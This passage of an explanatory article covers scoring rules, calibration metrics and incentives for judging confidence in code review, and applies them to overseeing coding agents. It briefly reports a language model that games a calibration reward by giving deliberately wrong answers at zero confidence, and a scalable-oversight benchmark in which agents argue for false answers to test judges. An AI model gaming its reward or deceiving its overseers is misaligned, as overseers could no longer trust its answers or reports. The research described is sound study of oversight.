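| 95% | 0.90 / −0.90 | 0.99 / −2.61 | 0.93 / −3.32 |
| 99% | 0.98 / −0.98 | 1.00 / −2.92 | 0.99 / −5.64 |
| 100% | 1 / −1 | 1 / −3 | 1 / no limit |

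The logarithmic penalty is the milder of the two proper penalties up to slightly above 80 percent confidence. From about 90 percent it is harsher, and it grows by one point each time the reviewer's remaining doubt halves. The three reviewers keep their new order, averaging 0.42 for A, 0.12 for C and −0.35 for B.

The unlimited penalty is a serious practical problem. A reviewer who even once reports 100 percent confidence in a faulty change has an average score of minus infinity permanently, however careful the rest of their work is. The usual remedy is to cap the confidence a reviewer can report. With a cap of 99 percent, no verdict can score below −5.64, but a reviewer who is 99.9 percent sure can't say so.

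Even so, the quadratic score hardly distinguishes between degrees of near-certainty. A wrong verdict loses 2.92 points at 99 percent confidence and 3.00 at 99.99 percent, although the higher confidence implies a hundredth as many mistakes.

### Marks in steps

Certainty-based marking is a simpler scheme for teachers that avoids percentages. Moodle, an online course platform, offers it and credits it to Gardner-Medwin at University College London. According to Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, students choose certainty level 1, 2 or 3 with each answer. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks respectively, and a wrong one gets 0, −2 or −6.

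The expected marks at the three levels are

level 1: *p*

level 2: 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2

level 3: 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6

Level 2 overtakes level 1 where 4*p* − 2 = *p*, at 67 percent, and level 3 overtakes level 2 where 9*p* − 6 = 4*p* − 2, at 80 percent. Comparing the marks gained and lost is a faster way to find the same thresholds. Going from level 1 to level 2 gains 1 mark if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score when the odds of being right are better than 2 to 1. Going from level 2 to level 3 gains 1 or loses 4, so the odds must be better than 4 to 1.

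On the graph, the scheme is three straight lines, and the best available score follows whichever line is highest, switching lines at 67 and 80 percent. The scheme is proper because a student never gains on average by choosing the wrong level. It is not strictly proper, since a student who is 81 percent sure and one who is 99 percent sure both choose level 3.

Reviewer A would average 1.7, C 0.8 and B 0.3. A reviewer who guessed every time and always chose level 1 would average 0.5, so B again does worse than guessing.

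Buttons for the three confidence levels would be easy to add to a code-review page. Moodle defines the levels by their marks because words such as "sure" mean different things to different people. But when one bad merge is very expensive, a lead needs to distinguish 85 percent confidence from 99 percent, and the top level covers both.

### Karlsson and Lunander's continuous marks

Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, start by requiring that a right answer earn exactly the probability the student stated, so "80 percent" earns 0.80. They then work out the penalty for wrong answers that gives students their best expected score when they state their true confidence.

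The reward rises at a constant rate of 1, so the penalty must grow at the rate of the odds, *x*/(1 − *x*), where *x* is the stated probability. Adding up that growth gives the score for a wrong answer:

*x* + ln(1 − *x*) + constant

The constant is set so that an honest guess scores 0 on average. With two options, it is ln 2 − 1, or about −0.31. A wrong answer then scores −0.50 at 50 percent confidence, −0.62 at 60, −1.12 at 80, −2.35 at 95 and −3.92 at 99.

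The formula gives minus infinity for a wrong answer at 100 percent confidence, so Karlsson and Lunander replace that score with −5, which is just low enough that someone who is 99 percent sure still prefers to say 99. This change makes the rule slightly improper near 100 percent, though that hardly matters in an exam. On their four-option test, which they gave to 126 statistics students, anyone more than 99.26 percent sure did best by claiming certainty.

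Karlsson and Lunander also mention an earlier experiment by Ben-Simon and colleagues in 1997, in which a right answer added the stated confidence to the score and a wrong one subtracted it. They reject this rule, which is essentially the linear signed score, because it does not make honesty the best strategy. They credit Boldt with a continuous quadratic rule in 1971.

Their own marks are easier to explain than 2*yc* − *c*², at least when the answer is right. But they bring back the noise from lucky and unlucky guesses in reviewers' scores, because an honest guess scores +0.50 if right and −0.50 if wrong. Taking half a point off every right verdict and adding half a point to every wrong one would fix this without changing which confidence it is best to report, but the marks would be harder to explain because a right answer at 80 percent would no longer earn 0.80.

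All of these rules depend on people wanting the highest expected total. Karlsson and Lunander point out that a pass mark changes what students aim for, because a student who knows little may have a better chance of passing by overstating confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues paid a bonus only for averages above 0.3, which could encourage the same gamble even if they had used a proper score. A prize for the top reviewer could also encourage it.

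### The same scores as rewards for language models

Researchers now train language models to state honest confidence by using these scores as rewards. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a capped logarithmic score on trivia questions. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63 percent. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier score. On questions that require combining several passages, the gap was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for being right, and accuracy was about the same. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward. The point for a right answer is essential. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence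 calibration*, trained a small model on the logarithmic or Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero, because a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns a perfect score. A code reviewer giving a yes-or-no verdict can't earn a perfect score this way, because being sure that the verdict is wrong means being sure of the opposite verdict, and the lowest confidence the scale allows is a guess.

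### Choosing a rule from the costs of errors

Reporting confidence honestly gives the best expected score under every strictly proper rule, so the most useful guide for choosing between them is what the team lead will do with the score.

In the earlier billing program example, merging a faulty change costs $50,000 and blocking a sound one costs $500. Merging is therefore worth the risk only if the odds that the change is sound are better than 100 to 1, a probability just above 99 percent. If that were the only decision that mattered, two buttons would be enough. "Not sure enough" would score 0, and "sure enough" would score 1 if right and −100 if wrong. Tan and colleagues describe a marking scheme of this kind, which they credit to Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence needed to make answering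 worthwhile.

Most teams have many such thresholds, because a typo on a help page and a change to the payment code carry different risks. Tan and colleagues take a weighted sum of the marks over all possible thresholds and prove that the total is strictly proper if every weight is positive. Gneiting and Raftery describe a converse result by Schervish from 1989, which shows that nearly every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of threshold decisions. The quadratic score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold *q* a weight proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), so the thresholds near 0 and 1 count most.

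These weights can change which reviewer scores higher. Suppose reviewers D and E each approve 100 changes, of which 97 are sound. D always reports 99.9 percent confidence, and E always reports 90 percent. D scores higher under the quadratic rule (0.88 to 0.86), but E scores higher under the logarithmic rule (0.75 to 0.70).

Both rankings are reasonable. If the lead merges anything above 95 percent, using D's number leads to the right decision, since 97 percent is enough, while using E's number means holding back changes that should be merged. If the lead requires 99 percent, they would wrongly merge changes based on D's number and correctly hold them based on E's. Teams that face thresholds like the one in the billing case should probably prefer the logarithmic score with a cap. For everyday review, where stakes vary and someone might click "100 percent" by accident, the quadratic score is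 the safer default.

A designer can fit a stepped scheme directly to the costs. For switch points at 80, 95 and 99 percent, each extra mark for a right verdict must come with an extra penalty of 4, 19 and 99 marks, respectively, for a wrong one. Right verdicts then earn 1, 2, 3 or 4, and wrong ones get 0, −4, −23 or −122. One mistake at the top level cancels about 30 correct verdicts there, so a single unlucky case in a hundred reviews could decide the ranking. Only the ratio between reward and penalty is fixed, so the designer can shrink the last step. Adding 0.1 marks to the reward instead of 1 would add 9.9 to the penalty, which brings the worst score to −32.9 and leaves the switch point at 99 percent.

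The harm from a mistake may also differ between accepting and rejecting. The quadratic score treats the verdicts "right" and "wrong" alike, and Gneiting and Raftery note an argument by Winkler that symmetric rules do not always reward skill appropriately. In the billing case, a change that is 5 percent likely to be right and one that is 30 percent likely will both be blocked, but a well-calibrated reviewer can expect a quadratic score of 0.81 on the first and 0.16 on the second. A rule with all its thresholds above 90 percent would give no credit for telling them apart and no reason to report those low probabilities honestly. That matters if the lead later wants to know which blocked changes deserve a second look.

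## What a single score hides: calibration and discrimination

Under the quadratic score, reviewers A, C and B average 0.435, 0.16 and −0.09. All three got seven of ten verdicts right, so the differences come from their confidence. But a team lead who sees only the averages can't tell whether B's percentages are too high or B is most confident about the wrong verdicts, and the two faults need different remedies.

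The average combines how often the person is right, whether their stated percentages match how often they are right (calibration), and whether they are more confident when right than when wrong (discrimination).

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formula:

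Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error and resolution are calculated from verdicts grouped by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its verdicts that were right. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the person's overall share of right verdicts, *a*. Both averages weight each group by its number of verdicts. Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*).

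Reviewer A said 95 percent five times and was always right, and said 60 percent five times and was right twice. A's overall share is 0.7, so

calibration error = ½(1 − 0.95)² + ½(0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.021

resolution = ½(1 − 0.7)² + ½(0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.090

uncertainty = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210

| Reviewer | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.021 | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.141 |
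| B | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.2725 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

C has no calibration error but also no resolution, and B would become C by saying 70 instead of 95. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its Brier score is lower than its uncertainty, meaning that resolution exceeds calibration error. A passes this test, B fails, and C's Brier score only equals its uncertainty.

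The parts add up because squared error within a group has two sources: the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and the scatter of right and wrong verdicts around that accuracy. When A says 60 percent and is right 40 percent of the time, the gap is between 60 and 40, and the scatter is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A's 95 percent group has no scatter because every verdict in it was right, so the average scatter across the groups is 0.12. Without grouping, the scatter is 0.21. Resolution is the amount by which grouping reduces the scatter, which here is 0.09.

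Since the quadratic signed score is 1 minus four times the Brier score, it splits the same way:

*Q* = (2*a* − 1)² + 4 × resolution − 4 × calibration error

For A, this is 0.16 + 0.36 − 0.085 = 0.435. The first term depends only on accuracy, and is what C gets.

Siegert also shows that calibration error is how much the Brier score would improve if each stated percentage were replaced with the share that turned out right. For A, that means reading "95" as 100 and "60" as 40, which lowers the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.120. But reading "60" as 40 reverses A's verdict on the basis of five cases. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the split, when calculated from a sample, overstates how much such corrections can achieve.

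*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution doesn't depend on whether confidence is higher on the verdicts that are more often correct. If A had said 60 percent on the five verdicts that were all correct and 95 percent on the other five, resolution would still be 0.090. The mistake would appear in the calibration error, which would rise to 0.231.

When people rate their own judgements, the outcome is their own performance (Fleming and Lau, 2014, *How to measure metacognition*), so the uncertainty term depends on how often they are right. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes uncertainty as inherent to the data, as it is when forecasters predict rain. A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time has an uncertainty of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for one who is right 70 percent of the time. Comparing two reviewers'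 Brier scores therefore partly compares their accuracy, which depends on how hard their assigned changes were.

The grouping works well for people who answer in round numbers. If a reviewer uses a slider and never gives the same percentage twice, every group contains one verdict, the resolution term cancels the uncertainty term, and the whole Brier score counts as calibration error. Yates published an alternative split in 1982 that avoids groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) gives its components as the gap between average stated probability and accuracy, the spread of the stated probabilities, and how closely they rise and fall with correctness. A's average stated probability is 77.5 percent, 7.5 points above A's accuracy. It is 85 percent on right verdicts and 60 percent on wrong ones, the same separation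 that raised A's linear score.

### Expected calibration error

Machine learning usually measures calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at each confidence level. ECE is ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.125 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for C. *Are You Really Sure?* applies the same measure to people's confidence in their own predictions. ECE is easier to interpret than a squared error, since 0.25 means that B's percentages are off by 25 points on average. It doesn't show whether they are too high or too low, so a lead should also compare average confidence with overall accuracy.

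Researchers usually sort the stated percentages into bins, such as 50 to 60 and 60 to 70, and the choice of bins changes the result. With a single bin from 50 to 100, A's ECE falls from 0.125 to 0.075, because A is too cautious at 95 percent and too confident at 60, and the two errors partly cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies this cancellation as one of two errors in binned ECE. The other is sampling noise, which grows as bins narrow and hold fewer verdicts.

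Noise pushes ECE upwards because any chance gap between confidence and accuracy counts as error, whichever direction it goes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reviewer gives 20 verdicts at each of five confidence levels: 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95 percent. Chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.07. With 8 verdicts at each level, the average is about 0.11. Those 40 verdicts are as many as each participant gave in each stage of *As Confidence Aligns*.

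Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same problem when they simulated a perfectly calibrated model. With 200 predictions in 15 bins, ECE consistently indicated large errors. In an experiment described in *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), a perfectly calibrated model could get a higher ECE than a mediocre one when there was little data.

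Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. They found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and they propose adding bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. They used this method to choose a confidence correction for each of ten image classifiers. It led to the same choice as a more careful estimate of the true error for seven of them, compared with three for ordinary ECE.

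Another approach, in *V-ECE* (2026), is to learn a correction from some of the data and measure how much it helps on the rest. A poor correction then makes the estimate too low instead of too high. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE from a finite sample without assumptions. A lead who compares reviewers by ECE should at least use the same bins and the same number of verdicts for each.

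Even a perfect estimate of ECE would not measure discrimination. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a reviewer who always says 99 percent and is right 97 times in 100 has an ECE of only 0.02.

### The area under the curve

The area under the curve (AUC) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict from a reviewer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong verdict from the same reviewer, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one.

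A has 7 right and 3 wrong verdicts, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. In 15 pairs, the right verdict has 95 percent confidence and the wrong one has 60. The other 6 are ties at 60 percent, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (15 + 3)/21 = 0.86. All of B's and C's pairs are ties, so each has an AUC of 0.5.

The curve plots the share of right verdicts above a cut-off for "high confidence" against the share of wrong verdicts above it, as the cut-off varies. With a cut-off between 60 and 95 percent, 5 of A's 7 right verdicts are above it and none of the wrong ones are. Joining that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the graph gives a curve with an area of 0.86 under it.

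Ties matter more for people than for machines because people like round numbers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the AUC to judge AI agents' confidence in their own work. Its printed formula counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence, so applied literally, it would give C a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

The AUC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. A could say 51 and 50.5 percent instead of 95 and 60 and still get 0.86. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who is right 60 percent of the time and says 90 percent on every right answer and 80 percent on every wrong one. This person's AUC is 1, the highest possible. Their Brier score is 0.262, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time, because they are 80 percent confident in answers that are all wrong. A lead who knew what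 these percentages meant would have an almost ideal reviewer, but one who took them at face value would merge a lot of faulty code.

### Adjusting for skill: meta-*d′*

The AUC also rises with skill at the task. Someone who can't tell sound changes from faulty ones at all is right only by chance, so their confidence can't separate their right verdicts from their wrong ones, however well they know their own abilities.

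Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, can adjust for this. It assumes that each change gives the reviewer an impression of soundness, which is stronger on average for sound changes than for faulty ones. The strengths of these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for sound changes and one for faulty changes. The reviewer says "right" whenever the impression is above some threshold.

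Skill, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Calculating it means converting each acceptance rate to a number of standard deviations above or below average, then subtracting the number for faulty changes from the number for sound ones. A reviewer who accepts 84 percent of sound changes and 16 percent of faulty ones has a *d′* of 1 − (−1) = 2. A reviewer who accepts 69 percent of sound changes and 31 percent of faulty ones has a *d′* of 1.

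An ideal reviewer would be more confident the further their impression of a change lay from the threshold between calling it sound and calling it faulty. Signal detection theory therefore predicts how well confidence could separate right verdicts from wrong ones at each level of skill. If the reviewer is equally accurate on sound and faulty changes, the best possible AUC is about 0.66 at a *d′* of 1 and about 0.80 at a *d′* of 2. A lead who used AUC to compare ideal reviewers at these two levels would think the more skilled one had better self-knowledge, even though both base their confidence on all the information they have.

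Maniscalco and Lau's meta-*d′* reverses the calculation. It is the skill an ideal reviewer would need to produce the observed separation. If a reviewer has a *d′* of 2 but an AUC of only 0.66, meta-*d′* is 1, and dividing it by *d′* gives an efficiency of 0.5. Fleming and Lau would take this to mean that half of the evidence behind the verdicts was lost when the reviewer rated their confidence.

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 such measures on data from six perception experiments. All 17 fell, as they should, when Rahnev lowered the confidence of some right answers and raised the confidence of some wrong ones. Changing the confidence of 6 percent of the answers in one dataset cut meta-*d′* from 1.14 to 0.72. Easier tasks raised the AUC by an average of 2.29 standard deviations and meta-*d′* by 2.47. They lowered the ratio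 of meta-*d′* to *d′* by only 0.18, so dividing by *d′* removes most of the effect of skill.

The ratio is hard to use on individuals, though. When Rahnev compared the same people on different days, using 400 answers each time, the ratio's reliability was only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers had a reliability of 0.75, but perhaps only because it partly measures task skill, which is fairly stable. Rahnev recommends at least 100 answers per person, and ideally 400 for comparing people. A reviewer who checks five changes a day would need 16 working weeks to reach 400.

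Rahnev also warns that mixing easy and hard cases inflates the scores, and that a ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that evidence was lost. Because real code changes vary widely in difficulty, meta-*d′* seems better suited to a test with planted bugs of similar difficulty than to everyday review. It measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect judgments, so a reviewer can have an ideal ratio while stating percentages that are far too high.

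### Two reviewers with the same score

Suppose reviewers F and G each judge 200 changes and get 160 right. F reports 80 percent confidence every time. G reports 98 percent confidence on 100 verdicts, of which 95 are right, and 86 percent on the other 100, of which 65 are right.

| Reviewer | Calibration error | Resolution | ECE | AUC | Quadratic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
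| G | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

G's overconfidence exactly cancels the benefit of G's better separation. But G is more useful to a lead choosing what to recheck, because 35 of G's 40 mistakes are in the less confident half.

G needs to learn what the percentages mean. A table showing that "98" has meant 95 and "86" has meant 65 would be a good start, and if G adopted those numbers, the average score would rise to 0.45. *Are You Really Sure?* supports this kind of training. Showing people how well their confidence matched their accuracy brought the two closer together than no training did. Asking people to consider why they might be wrong also did this, but they found it more demanding and liked it less. In a later experiment with AI advice, calibration training reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance, so the lead shouldn't assume that G will approve fewer faulty changes.

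The same table would not help F, who already says 80 percent and is right 80 percent of the time. F needs to learn which verdicts are less reliable. One plausible exercise is to rank a batch of past verdicts from most to least doubtful, see which were wrong, and look for warning signs, such as untested code paths. Under signal detection theory, the best possible AUC at 80 percent accuracy is about 0.76. G nearly reaches this, which suggests that F has room to improve.

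### One score or several?

The best argument for a single score is that separate measures are easy to game. If the lead paid reviewers for low ECE, A could lower theirs from 0.125 to 0 by saying 70 percent every time, and the lead could no longer tell which verdicts to recheck. If the lead paid for high AUC, only the order of the percentages would count, so reviewers would have no reason to make them match how often they are right. A strictly proper score avoids both problems because it rewards calibration and separation together.

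A single score also gives an experiment a clear main result. A researcher who tests a useless review tool on five independent measures, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, has a 23 percent chance of finding at least one "improvement". Naming one measure in advance keeps that risk at 5 percent. A single score is also better suited to small samples. The 2025 review of calibration metrics reports that the square root of the Brier score was one of only two measures in a comparison that stayed consistent as the amount of data changed, while ECE shrinks with more data.

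One argument for using several measures is that F and G's identical scores would lead a manager to give them the same training. Similarly, a tool might help reviewers spot their doubtful verdicts but also make them overconfident, leaving the average score unchanged. A researcher would then discard the tool, when a little calibration training could have fixed the overconfidence. A higher score might also mean only that someone had easier changes to review. Rahnev recommends using several measures for reasons like these. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports a related problem in tests of AI agents on long tasks, where averaging over all stages of a task hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later ones.

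Rabanser and colleagues report calibration, AUC and the Brier score separately for each AI agent, but use only the Brier score when they combine predictability with other qualities into an overall rating. They leave safety out of that rating because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent. A similar choice arises in forecasting tournaments. *Weighted brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* extends the splits of Murphy and Yates to weighted Brier scores suited to these tournaments.

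The disagreement is mostly about what the score is for. One proper score, chosen in advance, is better for paying reviewers, ranking them or reporting a trial's main result, provided that everyone judges comparable changes. To decide how to train someone, the lead needs the score's parts, which Murphy's split provides without changing the total. With only 20 or 30 verdicts, though, the parts are mostly noise, and the lead would do better to look at accuracy and average confidence alongside the score.

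## Scoring oversight of an agent that is usually right

Suppose a coding agent opens 100 changes, of which 95 are sound and 5 are faulty. A reviewer approves all of them without reading any and claims certainty every time. On the linear score, the reviewer gains one point 95 times and loses one point 5 times, for an average of 0.90. The quadratic score subtracts 3 points for each mistake made with certainty, but the average is still 0.80.

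Another reviewer reads every change, catches four of the five faulty ones, wrongly rejects five sound ones, and is 80 percent sure of every verdict (*c* = 0.6). This reviewer gets 94 verdicts right and 6 wrong.

| Reviewer | Faulty changes caught | Sound changes rejected | Accuracy | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reads carefully | 4 of 5 | 5 of 95 | 94% | 0.53 | 0.70 |

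The reviewer who does the job comes second on accuracy and on both scores.

A proper scoring rule doesn't fix this. Under such a rule, people can expect to score best by reporting what they believe, but someone who works harder isn't guaranteed to outscore someone who doesn't. Honest reporting even helps a reviewer who checks nothing, who could say "right, 95 percent sure" every time and score 0.81.

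The careful reviewer's problem is partly poor calibration. Of the nine changes this reviewer rejected at 80 percent confidence, only four were faulty. Calibrated reports of "right, 56 percent sure" on those nine and "right, 99 percent sure" on the other 91 would have averaged 0.87 on the quadratic score. That is only 0.06 more than the score for not looking, even though the reviewer found four of the five faults. To gain that 0.06, the reviewer has to call every change "right" and express all doubt through the percentages. Few people are likely to do that. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing a coding agent were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

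### Always believing the agent

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes the same problem in research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers had usually compared methods by the accuracy of the judge, the person or weaker model that decides whether to believe the AI. To show the flaw in this measure, the paper describes a deliberately useless method called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90 percent of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be over 90 percent accurate. The paper argues that this would beat any real method that pairs a weak judge with a strong agent.

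Their alternative is the agent score difference:

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. This judge tends to believe whatever the agent argues, but believes it more when it is true.

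If the agent's reward is the judge's belief in its answer, the difference between the rewards for a true answer and a false one is how much the agent gains by telling the truth. OpenTrust scores 0 because the judge fully believes both answers. The measure also doesn't depend on how often today's agents are right, which matters if later agents are less honest.

This difference can't replace a measure of accuracy, though. A judge who gives 0.2 to true answers and 0.1 to false ones has a difference of 0.69, more than twice that of the judge in the example, yet considers every answer probably false. If the agent is right 95 times in 100, this judge will wrongly doubt all 95 correct answers.

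Logarithms become infinite when a judge gives an answer zero probability, so the experiments used a version based on the Brier score, which simplifies to 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)). A small language model judged answers to 100 maths problems. It scored 1.24 working alone and 1.37 to 1.42 with debates between two AIs. Being able to question a single AI that argued for an assigned answer lowered its score to between 0.28 and 0.37. These agents argued for false answers because the researchers told them to, and a model that deceives for its own reasons might do it differently.

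### Averaging sound and faulty changes separately

The Brier version equals the judge's signed belief when the agent is right minus the judge's signed belief when it is wrong. A team lead can calculate a similar score. The lead can't see each change in both a sound and a faulty version, but can compare a reviewer's results on sound changes with their results on faulty ones.

This can be done by averaging the linear score separately over the 95 sound changes and the 5 faulty ones, then taking the midpoint of the two averages. The reviewer who approves everything averages +1 on the sound changes and −1 on the faulty ones, for a midpoint of 0. The careful reviewer averages 0.6 × (90 − 5)/95 = 0.54 on the sound changes and 0.6 × (4 − 1)/5 = 0.36 on the faulty ones, for a midpoint of 0.45. Anyone who reports the same signed belief every time gets 0.

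The same correction for plain verdicts is called balanced accuracy. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows why it is needed, using a benchmark in which language models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. About 53 percent of the records are unsafe, so answering "unsafe" every time earns an F1 of 0.690, higher than five real models that had some ability to distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Under balanced accuracy, answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

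Studies of AI advice also separate the two kinds of case, and many record the person's own answer first. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two rates:

- Relative AI reliance. Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, this is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance. Among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, this is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

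In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was 86 percent accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of the advice people saw was wrong. When the AI gave no explanations, people switched to its answer in 29.6 percent of the cases where switching would help (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer in 71.9 percent of the cases where switching would hurt (relative self-reliance). They mostly kept their own answers, and they switched almost as often when it would hurt (28.1 percent) as when it would help. This suggests that they could not reliably recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9 percent as a sign that they could.

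*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) divides the first of these switching rates by the second. A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. For the hotel reviews, the ratio is 1.05 without explanations and 1.27 with them.

Researchers disagree about the labels as well as the rates. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three schemes, in which giving up a wrong answer for the AI's right one is labeled "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance", respectively. Comparing over-reliance across studies therefore requires checking which scheme each one used.

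### Why nobody should be paid on the balanced average

The balanced average is useful for describing reviewers, but paying them according to it gives them a reason to misreport their confidence. It divides the total score for sound changes by 95 and the total score for faulty ones by 5, so each faulty change counts 19 times as much as a sound one.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a change is sound with probability *q* and reports a signed belief of *b*. With the quadratic score, which is honest when every case counts equally, the expected contribution to the balanced average is proportional to

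*q*(2*b* − *b*²) + 19(1 − *q*)(−2*b* − *b*²).

This is highest where its slope is zero:

*q*(1 − *b*) = 19(1 − *q*)(1 + *b*)

The reported probability that the change is sound is (1 + *b*)/2. Solving for it gives

reported probability = *q* / (*q* + 19(1 − *q*)).

Reviewers score best when they divide their honest odds that a change is sound by 19. A reviewer who is 95 percent sure should report 50 percent. One who is 80 percent sure should report 17 percent, which means calling the change wrong with 83 percent confidence. Under the linear score, reviewers do best by claiming certainty that a change is right whenever they are more than 95 percent sure of it, and certainty that it is wrong otherwise.

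*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general result, which it credits to Gneiting and Ranjan. When a proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is each outcome's true probability times its weight, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The dilemma in the title comes from scoring forecasts only on disasters, which rewards forecasters for always predicting one. In a simulation, one forecaster used all the available information and another added 2.5 to the same forecasts. Their mean squared errors were 0.67 and 6.96 over all outcomes, but 2.12 and 1.61 over the most extreme 5 percent, where the biased forecaster scored better. A lead who reviews verdicts only after an outage makes the same mistake, and will give the most credit to whoever objects to everything.

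### Weighting by cost

In the billing example, merging a faulty change costs $50,000 and blocking a sound one costs $500. Approving all 100 changes costs $250,000. The careful reviewer misses one fault and blocks five sound changes, which costs $52,500.

But someone who blocks all 100 changes without reading them costs only $47,500, because a missed fault is now so expensive that rejecting everything is the cheapest strategy. If a blocked sound change costs 1 and a missed fault costs *k*, approving everything costs 5*k*, careful reading costs *k* + 5 and blocking everything costs 95. Careful reading is cheapest when *k* is between 1.25 and 90. That range covers a lot of ordinary work, though a team should check that its own *k* falls inside it.

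Adding up the costs of decisions is a fair way to judge them, but it ignores confidence. Multiplying each quadratic score by the cost of the error that was possible on that change, $50,000 if it was faulty and $500 if it was sound, would account for confidence but distort reports in the same way as the balanced average, with a factor of 100 instead of 19. A reviewer who is 99 percent sure that a change is sound would then do best by reporting about 50 percent.

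Weights are harmless if the lead fixes them before anyone knows whether the change is sound. A change to the payment code can count ten times as much as one to a help page, because the weight multiplies the score equally whether the change turns out to be sound or not. The lead can also safely weight decision thresholds, as the logarithmic score does. Lerch and colleagues tested comparable rules for forecasts of quantities, and the informed forecaster again ranked first under these rules, which still emphasised extremes. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) extends the approach to forecasts that give a single number instead of probabilities.

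### Comparing the reviewer with a fixed policy

Another remedy is to subtract the best score a reviewer could get without reading anything. On the quadratic score, that is 0.81, from answering "right, 95 percent sure" every time. After the subtraction, the reviewer who approves everything with certainty gets −0.01. The careful reviewer gets −0.11 with the confidence they reported, but would have gotten +0.06 if they had been calibrated.

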